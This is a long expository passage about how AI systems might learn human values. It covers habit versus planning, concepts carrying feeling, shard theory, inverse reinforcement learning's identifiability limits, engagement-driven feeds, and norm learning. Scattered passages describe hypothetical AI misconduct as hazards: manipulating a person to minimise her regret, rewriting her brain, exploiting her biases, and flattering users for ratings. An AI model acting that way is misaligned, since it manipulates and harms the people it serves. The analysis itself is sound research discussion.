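*Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) describes a task in which habits and plans lead to different choices. Seventeen adults each played 201 rounds in a brain scanner. In every round they chose between two Tibetan characters, which served only as labels. One character led to a pink pair of options 70% of the time and a blue pair 30% of the time, and the other did the reverse. They then chose one option from that pair, and it either paid money or didn't. The chance of a payment drifted between 25% and 75%, so participants had to keep learning.

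Rounds with an unusual transition help distinguish habit learners from planners. Suppose a player picks the character that normally leads to pink, but lands on blue and wins. A habit learner would pick the same character again because it led to a win, while a planner would switch because the other character is more likely to lead to blue. If the win makes the blue pair seem worth one point more, the planner's estimate rises by 0.7 for the other character and by only 0.3 for the one the player chose.

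The players did some of each. A win made them more likely to repeat their first choice, as habit predicts, but the effect depended on whether the transition had been common or rare, as planning predicts. Daw and colleagues then fitted a model that combined the two:

value = w × planned value + (1 − w) × stored value

The median *w* was 0.39, so the typical player gave 39% of the weight to planning and 61% to stored values. Players differed a good deal, and the middle half had a *w* between 0.29 and 0.59.

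A designer can't use these percentages to estimate how much of Ana's evening is habit. The researchers studied a small group, chose a task that would keep people planning, and found no sign that play became more habitual over the session. A "stored value" that a player learned ten minutes ago is also very different from years of reaching for a phone.

The brain scans showed that activity in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain, reflected values from planning as well as from habit, and did so more strongly in people who planned more. This was unexpected because the activity follows prediction errors, which most researchers had assumed came from the habit system alone. Daw and colleagues suggested that planning might help to train habits, so that people memorise a choice they reached by planning and later repeat it without thinking it through again. If Ana once decided that she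 ought to call her friend every Sunday, and now does it automatically, her habit preserves a considered judgement.

### Counting only the plans

People's choices break the consistency conditions that a utility function has to satisfy. Muehlhauser suggested that this might happen because the three systems conflict, and that the planning system alone might have something closer to a utility function. If so, an AI designed to extrapolate human values, as in Yudkowsky's proposal, could start from the planning system and ignore the other two, which Muehlhauser regarded as approximations to it that need less computation. He was tentative because nobody knew how the brain combines the three systems or whether planning uses anything coherent.

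Yudkowsky was suspicious because the answer would be so convenient. He imagined someone jumping up afterwards to announce, "Love and friendship were actually in the other two!"

The planning system's consistency would make it easier to extrapolate, but that alone can't justify choosing it, because a person could pursue a trivial or cruel aim with perfect consistency. A better argument is that planning corrects the other two systems' mistakes. The rat that presses the lever for poisoned cheese is making a mistake by its own standards, and planning would stop it. This argument works when all three systems aim at the same outcomes and differ only in how well they reach them.

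A reader of Muehlhauser's post asked where the planning system's final goals come from. Their origin matters because the planning system needs *U*, the worth of each outcome in the formula, before it can calculate anything. If *U* comes partly from hunger, affection and feelings that Ana has learned, an AI that ignored everything except planning would discard what her plans are for. Planning can also serve bad goals, such as burglary. Another reader thought that the calculating part of his mind would accept killing a million people to save a million and ten, and that his reluctance came from somewhere else. He admitted that introspection is weak evidence, but Yudkowsky's joke depends on the same possibility.

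Muehlhauser also appealed to what he would embrace on reflection. This is a normative assumption, because it selects the planning system based on the person's approval, and neuroscience only describes what she is approving. Some people might not approve. Beren Millidge, who works on neuroscience and machine learning, believes many people would like to act less from instinct and habit and more from explicit plans. Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, replied that many would probably enjoy being more spontaneous. Neither offered survey evidence.

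I think the poisoned cheese example supports a narrower policy, under which an AI can discount a stored value when the person already knows something that makes it out of date. Ana knows that no message is coming tonight, so her assistant has a good reason to discount her urge to check her phone. It has no comparable reason to discount her warmth towards her friend, even if that is also a stored value.

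### Values as concepts that carry feeling

Sotala looked for human values in the concepts people form, and didn't assign them to any one of the three systems. He started out dissatisfied with utility functions. An economist can define a person's preferences by which options she picks in given circumstances, and can then predict her behaviour without knowing her reasons. Sotala argued that this is a poor definition of values because it leaves out her inner conflicts, what she enjoys, how her values change, and how she would apply them to something new.

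Sotala's example of something new is the aeroplane. American law used to hold that a landowner owned the air above the land, to an indefinite height. Taken literally, this meant that an airline would need permission from everyone whose land it crossed. Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. The change made air travel possible, and landowners lost little. From a record of their earlier preferences, an AI could learn that they wanted unlimited ownership upwards but not why, so it could not tell how little they would lose. An economist could add the reasons to the utility function, but would then need the kind of theory Sotala was asking for.

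Sotala's own definition uses the distinction between reward and value in reinforcement learning. Reward is what a learner receives now, while the value of a situation is the total reward the learner can expect from then on. To learn efficiently, a brain has to group situations that lead to similar rewards, even if they look different. Sotala proposed that human values are concepts that do this grouping. A person forms these concepts from situations in which she has received rewards, and she comes to value both the concepts and the situations for their own sake. For example, Ana may have helped one friend move house, sat up with another after a break-up and kept a secret for a third. Her concept of "loyalty" groups these acts because each brought her closer to a friend, though they looked quite different.

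Sotala cited a DeepMind system that learned to play 49 Atari games as evidence that learners form such groups. Researchers found that its representation of *Space Invaders* placed screens with similar values close together, including some that looked quite different. The comparison is suggestive, but the system learned from a game score and had no feelings about the game.

Feelings are the other half of the definition. Sotala suggested that the brain records at least part of a concept's value as a pleasant or unpleasant feeling attached to it. In one study he cites, high-school students' feelings about images connected with health-related behaviours predicted how much they engaged in those behaviours. Feelings depend on circumstances, as values should. A woman walking home alone at night may find a familiar street unpleasant because she has begun to sort streets into safe and dangerous. Sotala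 gave more weight to what people like than to what they merely want, since wanting without liking resembles a compulsion, but he called this a preliminary conjecture.

An AI using this definition would first identify the things that reward a particular person, including food, relief from pain, emotions and moral intuitions. It would then map her concepts and the feelings attached to them, and use the map to rank possible outcomes. It could also estimate how much reward she would get from living in an unfamiliar outcome, and therefore how she would come to value it.

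Sotala listed eight criteria for a good theory of human values and applied them to his own:

| Criterion | His assessment of his own definition |
|---|---|
| Realistic psychology | Based on research into emotion and moral judgement, but lacks theories that give reasoning a larger role |
| Allows for differences between people | Yes, because people find different things rewarding |
| Testable | Not yet specific enough to make new predictions |
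| Fits existing theories | Moderately well, though it leaves out sociology |
| Covers every kind of value | Yes, because any concept can be a value |
| Handles inner conflict and desires about desires | Partly, but it doesn't fully explain why people act against them |
| Handles changing values | Yes, because the brain constantly updates its value estimates |
| Extends to new situations | Yes, by simulating the person in them |

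If the AI ranks unfamiliar outcomes by the reward a person would get, it could rank rewriting her brain so that everything rewards her highly among them. As a safeguard, Sotala proposed judging the AI's own actions by her current values, so that it may rewrite her brain only if doing so is acceptable under those values. But her values may conflict, and he expected that the order in which she thinks through her dilemmas could affect which values she ends up with.

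His definition also only partly answers the question of Ana's dull visits. Sotala distinguishes intrinsic values, which survive when the original source of reward disappears, from instrumental ones, which don't, but he does not explain what puts a concept in one group or the other. If the brain keeps updating the value of "loyalty" from experience, a long run of unrewarding visits should eventually reduce that value.

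### Values learned from culture

In 2023 Millidge made the stronger claim that human values are mainly linguistic concepts. He thinks people learn them much as a language model learns from text, by predicting what others will say and do. A child hears thousands of judgements about who was kind, selfish or loyal, and she has to form concepts of these traits to predict the next judgement. At this stage she may know what loyalty is without caring about it.

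A child comes to care about loyalty through association. Adults praise her when she is loyal, and they use "loyal" alongside words like "good" that already have pleasant feelings attached. The brain represents related concepts close together, so the feeling spreads from one to its neighbours. Suppose "good" has a value of 10 and an unfamiliar political slogan has a value of 0. If repeating the two together moves the slogan a tenth of the way towards "good", and value changes evenly with distance, the slogan acquires a value of 1 without anyone having argued for it. Millidge thinks much propaganda works this way, and that the same process explains why people's opinions on logically unrelated political questions tend to be correlated.

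According to Millidge, these concepts guide action most when a person's basic needs are met. A starving person looks for food, but someone who is comfortable gets few strong rewards from her body, so she tends to ask what she *should* do and plan accordingly. Her culture supplies most of the answer. The cortex can also send signals to the brain areas that produce reward, making it rewarding to live up to a concept. This would explain why Ana's loyalty survives the dull visits, since acting as a loyal friend produces some reward even when her friend is poor company.

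The thesis gives reason for optimism about AI, because if people absorb their values largely from language, a system trained on human writing should form similar concepts. The remaining problem is to make it care about them. Millidge added that an AI doesn't need the drives that lead people to act against their stated values. He described his account as speculative and almost certainly wrong in many details.

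Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how the brain's reward circuits might inform AI safety, objected to separating bodily needs from other motivations. He put eating when hungry and impressing one's friends in the same category because both trigger innate rewards. A person who is warm and well fed still has strong rewards to pursue. Byrnes also saw no reason to treat words as special. A word can have two meanings, and people easily value one but not the other. Some people struggle to put their values into words, and some think in words much less than others.

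Millidge accepted much of this. He explained that by "linguistic" he meant abstract, high-level representations in the cortex, which language usually matches and helps to shape. This position is more plausible, since children love their parents before they can talk, but it is also weaker and less reassuring about AI. If language captures people's values only approximately, a system that learns from text may miss the values people find hard to put into words. He agreed that status is directly rewarding but pointed out that people seek it by living up to the standards around them. The same drive can therefore make someone a generous host in one community and a fierce debater in another.

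Kulveit objected that the old drives probably remain active in comfortable adults, since evolution had to make people pursue status and reproduction as well as food. These drives also steer the later layers of the brain, because a person's rewards influence what she learns about the world. Another participant in the discussion gave the example of babies, who stare at faces long before they have any practical use for recognising them. Millidge still held that people learn about the world mostly by prediction, whatever their goals, though he granted that goals affect what they pay attention to.

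Kulveit, who thinks of the mind as many interacting parts, worried that an AI which learned mainly from what people say would be learning mostly from the part that keeps track of social rules. It might pick up the values that spread best, whether or not they serve the people who repeat them. He thought some causes redirect a person's compassion into recruiting for the cause. Millidge answered that any commitment to something outside oneself has to draw on an existing motive, so this redirection need not be a fault. Both points seem right to me. The norm of visiting the sick redirects Ana's affection towards something useful, but another norm might exploit it.

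### Shard theory

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's shard theory, from 2022, combines Byrnes's starting point of simple innate rewards with Millidge's view that people's values concern things they have learned about, such as friends, and not the rewards themselves. A "shard" is an influence on decisions that past rewards have created and that becomes active in particular contexts. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, gives the example of seeing a friend smile. The smile triggers a reward, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet the friend or to tell a joke. With repetition, these thoughts form a friendship shard. When several shards are active, each pushes the person toward plans that lead to what it concerns, and the person's choice results from this competition.

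Pope and Turner argue that most values must be learned. Genes can't encode where in a particular brain the concept of a friend, or of death, will form, so they can't attach a feeling to it directly. They can specify only simpler signals, from which the values then develop. A critic objected that political attitudes are partly heritable. A defender replied that mathematical ability probably is too, though genes are unlikely to contain any mathematics, and that genes may influence how easily a brain learns something without specifying what it learns.

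The theory suggests another way for a value to survive when rewards are scarce. Ana's friendship shard makes her more likely to choose plans that involve her friend, and some of those plans lead to new rewards that strengthen the shard. It would also make her less likely to choose a plan that threatened the friendship. If someone offered Ana an electrode that gave her constant reward but left her indifferent to her friends, she could refuse, because the shard leads her to choose her friend's company over the reward that originally formed the shard.

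But learning in context may not be enough. In *Shard Theory*, a pseudonymous post that compares the theory with psychology and neuroscience, ErisApprentice (2024) found that the theory's emphasis on context fits what psychologists know about conditioning. ErisApprentice also argued that the theory neglects top-down influences, which may make learning less dependent on particular situations. For example, Ana might decide, after reading a novel, to become someone who visits the sick, and then visit a neighbour in a hospital she has never entered. Millidge similarly complained that the important shards are habits of thought, not behaviour.

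Shard theory also poses a problem for designers because it applies the word "values" to influences that other people might call desires. Ana's urge to pick up her phone counts as a shard because past rewards created it, it becomes active when she is tired, and it favours plans that keep it going. Her friend's smile may have rewarded her hundreds of times, but she has picked up the phone many thousands of times, so an AI that measured her values by past rewards might well rank the phone first.

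## What a person's choices reveal

Ana's assistant can't see the rewards and stored values in her brain, but it has a record of what she does. Economists have long worked from such records. In 1948 Paul Samuelson set out a theory of consumption based on revealed preference, which treats each choice as evidence of a ranking. Under this theory, if Ana eats cake when she could have had soup, she prefers cake to soup. Her choices must also be consistent, so she shouldn't choose soup over cake on another evening when nothing else has changed. The theory also assumes that she knows her options and picks the one she wants most.

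Inverse reinforcement learning applies the same idea to whole sequences of actions. The first algorithms, which Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, trace to 2000 and 2004, looked for the reward function under which the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by the widest margin. Most later ones assume that people are "noisily rational", meaning that they usually pick the better option but sometimes slip. For two options, the usual formula is

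P(cake) = e^R(cake) / (e^R(cake) + e^R(soup))

If Ana chooses cake on 27 evenings out of 30 and soup on the other 3, the formula gives cake a reward that is ln(27/3), or about 2.2, higher than the reward for soup. If she had chosen each 15 times, the difference would be 0.

The formula works well despite random slips, because they go in both directions. But tiredness pushes Ana towards cake every evening, and the formula treats this repeated mistake as a strong preference. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict very accurately when this person will smoke next and still be wrong about what he values.

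An observer can also be wrong about which options a person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys a product in flashy packaging because she was effectively unable to judge the cheaper one on its merits. A robot that thinks she compared the two will learn that she values flashy packaging. In the worst case, her choice is the one that her true reward ranks lowest among the options the robot thinks she had, and the robot moves strongly towards the opposite of what she wants. If cake was the only food in Ana's flat, her 27 evenings of cake are weak evidence that she prefers cake to soup.

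### Three explanations of the cake

Suppose the assistant knows all of Ana's options and has seen her eat cake every night. In Armstrong's notation, her behaviour is a planner *p* applied to a reward function *R*. At least three pairs fit:

| Planner | Reward | Prediction | Advice to the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks whatever has the highest reward | R(cake) = +1, everything else 0 | She eats cake | Serve cake |
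| Picks whatever has the lowest reward | R(cake) = −1, everything else 0 | She eats cake | Hide the cake |
| Follows a fixed routine and ignores the reward | R = 0 for everything | She eats cake | Do nothing |

None of these is a plausible account of a person, but the record doesn't rule any of them out. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour when given that reward function. The proof is short, because a planner can produce the observed behaviour whatever reward function it is given. Ana's record is therefore compatible with loving cake, hating it, or wanting to collect stamps.

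Other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are less serious. For example, doubling all of Ana's rewards doesn't change her ranking of foods. Some ambiguities disappear once the observer has seen her in enough different situations. The ambiguity Armstrong and Mindermann describe remains, because they assume from the start that the AI knows what the person would do in every situation.

The AI can't protect itself by choosing a cautious compromise either. Armstrong and Mindermann draw on an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues about how far an AI's result falls short of the best it could have achieved. Whatever the AI does, some reward function gives it a shortfall at least half as large as the worst possible, and the AI can't rule out that function if every reward function remains a candidate.

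When several explanations fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether the rule would help here. They measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object.

Their argument starts from the fact that a program can turn any pair that fits Ana back into her behaviour, by applying the planner to the reward. This takes one short instruction, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. But a program can also go the other way and build each pair in the table from her behaviour. For the first pair, it gives +1 to whatever she does and adds a planner that picks the highest number. If the shortest program for Ana's behaviour were a million characters long, each pair in the table might need a few dozen more. All three are therefore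 among the simplest pairs that fit. (The result depends on the programming language, since someone could invent a language that describes the sensible pair in a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that the basic instructions be short.)

A sensible pair has to contain much more, because it must specify which of Ana's choices are mistakes and how much worse off each one leaves her. Armstrong and Mindermann use the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences a judgement. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human bias would have to include the strength of anchoring for each product and each person. People also disagree about what is rational, and some change their minds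 after hearing an argument, so the account would depend partly on who wrote it.

This part of the argument is weaker, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture. Ana's brain presumably produces her behaviour by representing things she wants and working out how to get them. If the shortest program for her behaviour worked the same way, the sensible pair might add very little to its length.

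Even then, Occam's razor would leave a serious problem. Reversing both halves of the sensible pair gives an Ana who wants the opposite of what she really wants and plans in exactly the wrong way to get it. The two reversals cancel out, so her behaviour is the same. Reversing a sign takes only a few characters, so the two pairs are almost equally simple. A physicist could ignore the difference because both explanations make the same predictions, but Ana's assistant can't, because under one it should help her visit her friend and under the other it should prevent the visit.

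Looking inside a person's brain might help show what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a hand that only four tens can beat. She calls his bet. She may want his money and have worked out that he is unlikely to have four tens. Or she may want to seduce him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has them. Her choice is the same in both cases, but the calculations behind it differ, so someone who could read them might be able to tell which motive she had. They would first have to know which part of the calculation represents the cards and which represents Bob's confidence, and these parts aren't labeled in a human brain.

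### Regret as a clue to the true reward

People often agree when they judge one another's motives. For example, almost everyone regards anchoring as a bias, rather than as evidence that people really value paying more when their social security number ends in high digits. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share normative assumptions that did not come from observation alone and that a value learner also needs. They compare this to David Hume's argument that a description of what is cannot establish what ought to be without a further premise.

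Armstrong's suggestion about regret would supply such a premise. In *Normative assumptions* he imagines someone with an even chance of receiving a sword or an iPhone. She says she is happy when she gets the sword and unhappy when she gets the phone. If the AI assumes that expressions of regret are accurate, it can conclude that she prefers the sword.

The assumption about regret still doesn't show that she is rational. She might want the sword, intend to lie about it, and bungle the lie. To rule this out, the AI has to watch her over many attempts. If she keeps trying to get swords and keeps saying that she wanted one, the explanation that she is rational becomes much simpler than one that needs a new blunder each time. Simplicity is useful here because the assumption has already ruled out the worst alternatives.

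Armstrong pointed out the weaknesses himself. People hide their disappointment when a beloved relative gives them a present, so the AI needs to know when expressions of regret are sincere. Adding complicated exceptions would bring back the difficulty of telling biases from values. An AI that relied on regret alone might also try to minimise it, for example by making Ana forget her evenings or persuading her that they went well.

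Few people regret everything, as Turchin and Denkenberger's patient does, but less extreme regret can also mislead an AI. Someone with an eating disorder may feel intense regret after every proper meal and none after skipping one. An AI that inferred her true reward from her regret would help her to starve. Her regret distinguishes between choices, unlike the patient's, so the AI would need some other reason to distrust it.

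One remedy is to ask people which of their regrets are genuine. In a follow-up also titled *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong considers relying on people's statements about more than regret. If Ana says the next morning that she wishes she had gone to her friend's, the assistant can ask whether she would say the same next week. Her answer is useful only if the designer decides to trust it, which is another normative assumption.

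### Building known biases into the model

Evans and colleagues instead built two specific human weaknesses, false belief and hyperbolic discounting, into the planner. Hyperbolic discounting is a way of undervaluing the future that makes people abandon their own plans. Its simplest form values a reward *d* days away at 1/(1 + *d*) of its full value.

With this formula, $100 today counts as 100, while $110 tomorrow counts as only 55, so a person takes the $100. But $100 in 30 days counts as about 3.2, and $110 in 31 days as about 3.4, so she would rather wait the extra day. When the thirtieth day arrives, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

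Some people foresee this change and others don't. Evans and colleagues illustrate the difference with two diners who both prefer a vegetarian café to a doughnut shop. Alice sets off on the shortest route to the café, but it passes the doughnut shop and she goes in. Beth knows she would do the same, so she takes a longer route that avoids it. The researchers call Alice "naive" and Beth "sophisticated".

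Their program reasons backwards, from the route to the diner's preferences. It models many possible diners, each with her own tastes, beliefs, strength of discounting and tendency to make random errors, and calculates how likely each would be to take the observed route. In one test, a diner chose doughnuts twice and the café once, when she took the longer route. The program put the probability that she preferred the café at 59%. A version without discounting inferred that she preferred doughnuts and had to treat the café visit as a random error.

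The program also did not rule out other explanations. If a noodle shop on the longer route was closed, Beth might have set out for noodles without knowing this and settled for the café. When Evans and colleagues asked people to explain the routes, they offered the same kinds of explanation as the program, including temptation, false beliefs and simple preference. In the test with three meals, 54% of the 50 participants thought the diner preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 points, so the true split could easily be even, and the result only weakly supports the 59%.

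The researchers measured success by agreement with human judges, and they listed finding a better standard as a priority. Their method also rests on the normative assumption that the diner's true preference is the one she would have without discounting, which makes the doughnut a lapse by definition. Someone who thinks pleasure now is worth more than pleasure later could accept the same data and call the café plan a mistake. Some economists go further and doubt that people have consistent preferences beneath their biases.

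A learner that understands people's weaknesses could also take advantage of them. In *AIs should learn human preferences, not biases*, Armstrong (2022) summarises a paper he wrote with Rebecca Gorman. They modelled a recommendation system with different amounts of information about its users and concluded that it is more dangerous for an AI to know people's irrationalities than their values, because it can use the irrationalities to exploit people without giving them anything they want. An assistant that knows Ana can't resist cake after eight o'clock could keep the cake out of sight, but a bakery's app could use the same knowledge to time its advertisements.

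### When the assumed biases are wrong

No model of human bias will be exactly right, so it matters how much a small error can distort the inferred values. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases and compared a learner that knew the type of bias with one that always assumed noisy rationality. The wrong assumption distorted the inferences much more than the biases did. One simulated person was short-sighted and walked to a small reward because she couldn't see a larger one further off. A learner that assumed she had seen both inferred that the nearer reward must be almost as good.

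Biases could even help a learner that knew about them. A perfectly self-controlled diner would walk straight past the doughnut shop whether she found doughnuts mildly or extremely tempting, but Beth's detour shows that she is tempted.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that when a person can choose from a continuous range of actions, as in steering a car, an arbitrarily small error in the model of her behaviour can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. Their proof constructs a person whose behaviour differs from the model only at the exact actions the learner observes. They consider this coincidence unlikely in practice.

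Their second result is more encouraging. Under certain conditions,

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model of the person

where the constant *c* is larger when behaviour discriminates more sharply between different rewards. If researchers halve the error in their model, they also halve the largest error they should expect in the reward. For a short-sighted person, the error in the model is in turn limited by how far the researchers have misjudged her short-sightedness.

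The main condition is roughly that if raising some reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further doesn't make the action attractive again. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better should never make her switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found simple navigation problems that break this condition, and people who manage their own temptations may break it too. As doughnuts become more appealing, Beth might first take a detour to avoid them, then give up and head straight for them.

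They also tested the rule on ten people who played *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. A learner that assumed near-perfect play was wrong about where they were trying to land. The error shrank as the researchers made the learner's model of the players more accurate, and they saw no sign that a small mistake in the model led to a disastrous inference.

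The researchers could measure that error because they knew where the landing pad was, but nobody has an independent record of Ana's true reward. Hong and colleagues also assume that one reward function fits the data best, which sets aside the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann identified. Their result is a good reason to improve models of human bias when the goal is fairly clear, but a designer can't use it to determine whether cake is Ana's goal or a product of her bias.

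*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes two main ways to improve these models. Researchers can add biases by hand, as Evans and colleagues did, or train a system to learn the biases from data. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried the second approach in 2019 and found it difficult without some prior knowledge of the biases. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives the exact conditions under which several standard models of behaviour tolerate errors, and concludes that researchers will never realistically remove all error and ambiguity except perhaps in very narrow domains.

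### What users click and what they say they want

Social media companies infer preferences from behaviour on a very large scale. Their ranking systems predict which posts a person will click, share or linger over, and show her more of them. In 2022 Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan published a mathematical model of how this can go wrong, even when a company wants its users to be happy. In the model, the company sees only how much a user scrolls. The user has a reflective side, which looks ahead and decides whether the platform is worth using, and an impulsive side, which can keep her scrolling once she has started.

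Suppose, as a simplified example, that the first five posts Ana reads are each worth 3 to her on reflection, later ones are worth nothing, and each post costs her 1 in lost time. If she stops after five, she gains 15 and loses 5, so she is 10 better off. If the company makes its posts harder to put down and she reads twelve, she is only 3 better off. At sixteen she would be 1 worse off, and on reflection she would delete the app. The company would see the number of posts she reads rise from five to twelve and then drop to zero.

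But the company might also have reached twelve by finding better posts. If ten of the twelve were worth 3 each, Ana would be 18 better off. The count is the same in both cases, so the company can't tell from engagement whether it has helped her. In a model by Kleinberg and colleagues, changing some features of the content increases both engagement and happiness, while changing others increases engagement at the expense of happiness. The model doesn't measure how often the two diverge. Developers who train chatbots on users' ratings face a related problem, because people often give high ratings to flattery.

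In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) measured the gap on Twitter (now X). In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also gathered the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each user followed. The users then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. The researchers had preregistered their hypotheses.

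The chronological list is a useful comparison because it reflects each user's own decisions about whom to follow. If the algorithm's list is angrier, those decisions can't explain the difference. But a user might follow a quiet colleague and still enjoy his occasional angry tweet more than the rest, in which case the algorithm would be serving her well. Asking users about each tweet tests this possibility.

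The algorithm selected tweets that expressed more emotion and more hostility towards the other political side than those in the chronological list. Users said these tweets made them feel worse about that side. They also reported feeling happier, but angrier, sadder and more anxious too. The researchers had predicted the increase in happiness, but expected the other three emotions to decrease, on the theory that pleasant feelings bring users back. Users did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm chose for them, although earlier experiments at Twitter had found that people spend more time on the platform when the algorithm ranks their tweets.

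Milli and colleagues also built a third list for each user, made up of the collected tweets she said she most wanted to see. This list contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the algorithm's, but it may have contained more tweets that agreed with the user's opinions. On reflection, people may choose to hear from their own side, so ranking by stated preference could reduce hostility while making what people read more one-sided.

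This comparison was exploratory, and the researchers rearranged about twenty tweets per user, so it can't show what would happen if a platform ranked everything this way for a year. Economists have also often distrusted stated preferences, such as survey answers, because they may fail to predict behaviour and because people may give the answer they think the researcher wants. Platforms already use some survey answers in their rankings, and 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed at a workshop that this can help retain users. But users answer surveys far less often than they click, which makes their answers harder to predict.

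*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the X feeds of 715 American users, recruited in September and October 2024, with the broader values those users said they held. A language model labelled each post for 19 basic values, such as tradition, security and caring. The researchers measured the match with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings are the same, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

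Users' own values had an average correlation of 0.30 with the posts available from accounts they followed, but −0.15 with the values the algorithm promoted from among those posts. The second correlation is weak, but it is in the wrong direction. It was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, and slightly positive for Republicans in a replication.

Part of the explanation may be that some kinds of engagement reflect users' values better than others. The values in posts that users reposted tended to match their own, with correlations of 0.41 for Democrats and 0.28 for Republicans. Likes showed a similar but weaker pattern. Replies showed almost no correlation (−0.07 and 0.06), perhaps because people often reply to argue. Epstein and colleagues suggest that the algorithm wrongly counts these arguments as interest and shows users more posts to argue with. They have not tested this causally,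 and their data on users' own engagement came from only 961 actions by 149 people.

Replies made up 6.8% of those actions, but X's algorithm can give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. This weighting is a normative assumption, because a user's record doesn't show that she values posts she argues with more than posts she likes.

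## Socially accepted rules

Ana's choices also reflect rules that other people expect her to follow. If she visits her friend, the assistant's record won't show whether she wanted to go or felt she had to. Some researchers think an AI should learn such rules for their own sake, not only to correct its estimate of what Ana wants.

A value ranks outcomes, so an AI that maximises a value function looks for the single action that scores highest. A norm usually just rules out some actions and leaves the rest acceptable. For example, norms forbid the assistant to read the friend's medical records to find out how ill she is, but they leave it free to book a taxi or a courier. The assistant has to choose between those on some other basis, such as Ana's instructions. Some norms do require action, such as the norm of visiting the sick.

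Norms also come from negotiation, spoken or unspoken, between people who want different things or need to coordinate. Every driver wants to arrive alive, but none of them has to care whether traffic keeps left or right. An AI that looked for this rule in one driver's values would find only that she wants to avoid a crash.

### Learning what not to do

In 2019 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued for AI that follows norms instead of maximising inferred values. He reasoned that if people can keep improving their AI systems, they will eventually get systems that do what they want, so an early system only has to avoid a mistake bad enough to end that process. In his view, ordinary research already teaches systems what to do, but catastrophe happens when a system hasn't learned what *not* to do, and norms contain much of that knowledge.

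Shah thought norms would be easier to learn than values because people learn norms all the time. Children learn not to litter or take other people's things. An employer doesn't tell a cleaner not to smash the vases, because both rely on rules that no contract spells out. People find it much harder to say what they value, if they have values in the required sense at all. If AI were a tool and humans set the overall direction, people could take their time working that out.

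Evidence about norms can also be easy to find. If a carpet is clean although people pass it all day, they have probably been keeping their muddy shoes off it. Shah and his colleagues built a program that made this kind of inference in small simulated rooms, where an unbroken vase in people's path suggested that they had walked around it.

The proposal has gaps, some of which Shah pointed out himself. Most AI training maximises a score, and it isn't obvious how to express "follow the norms" as a score. A robot that took its rules literally might stay outside a burning flat because nobody had invited it in. A more worrying possibility is that a machine with superhuman skill could do harm while obeying human norms. People are free to be as interesting as they can, which is harmless because nobody is interesting enough to be dangerous, but a program could hold Ana's attention until morning without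 breaking any existing rule. People would have to make new norms about as fast as AI created the need for them.

### Why copying people isn't enough

Abram Demski argued in *Learning Normativity* (2020) that an AI would miss norms if it inferred a set of values and maximised it, because norms result from a complex negotiation that need not maximise any set of values. For example, if one flatmate wants music to stop at ten and the other at midnight, they may agree on eleven. He argued that an AI would also miss norms if it copied what people do, because people break their own rules. It would learn to speed on a road where most drivers exceed the limit.

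Demski's main example is language. Children hear plenty of mistakes, yet they learn to recognise them and avoid them in their own speech. Adults recognise wrong sentences more reliably than they produce right ones, and can often correct themselves. But native speakers can't state all the rules of their grammar, and the rules they can state have exceptions. Demski concluded that a learner of norms should draw on behaviour, people's judgements of right and wrong, and explicit rules, while treating all of this evidence as fallible, since even teachers and dictionaries can be wrong.

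The comparison with grammar works well for explaining how people learn norms. It is less helpful for deciding which norms deserve obedience because, unlike some social norms, the majority's grammar harms hardly anyone when it becomes the standard.

In 2024, Ninell Oldenburg and Tan Zhi-Xuan tested a way of learning norms from behaviour. Their simulated agents assumed that some shared set of rules existed and that most others obeyed it while pursuing their own desires. Suppose a newcomer thinks there is a 1% chance that a rule forbids walking on a lawn, and that 80% of people in a hurry would cut across without the rule but only 10% would with it. Seeing someone in a hurry walk around the lawn is then 4.5 times as likely if the rule exists (0.9 divided by 0.2). After five people do so, the newcomer's estimate rises to about 95%, and it would still be about 70% if a sixth person cut across.

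In the experiment, agents learned rules for managing a shared resource and for paying those who did work that benefited everyone. Newcomers picked up the rules of an existing group, and groups whose members started with different ideas of the rules came to agree. This doesn't refute Demski, since the agents needed an assumption that they could not learn from behaviour. They also lived in a small simulated world with a limited set of possible rules. In a real park, five people might walk around a lawn because it is flooded rather than because of a rule.

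### Standards for a role

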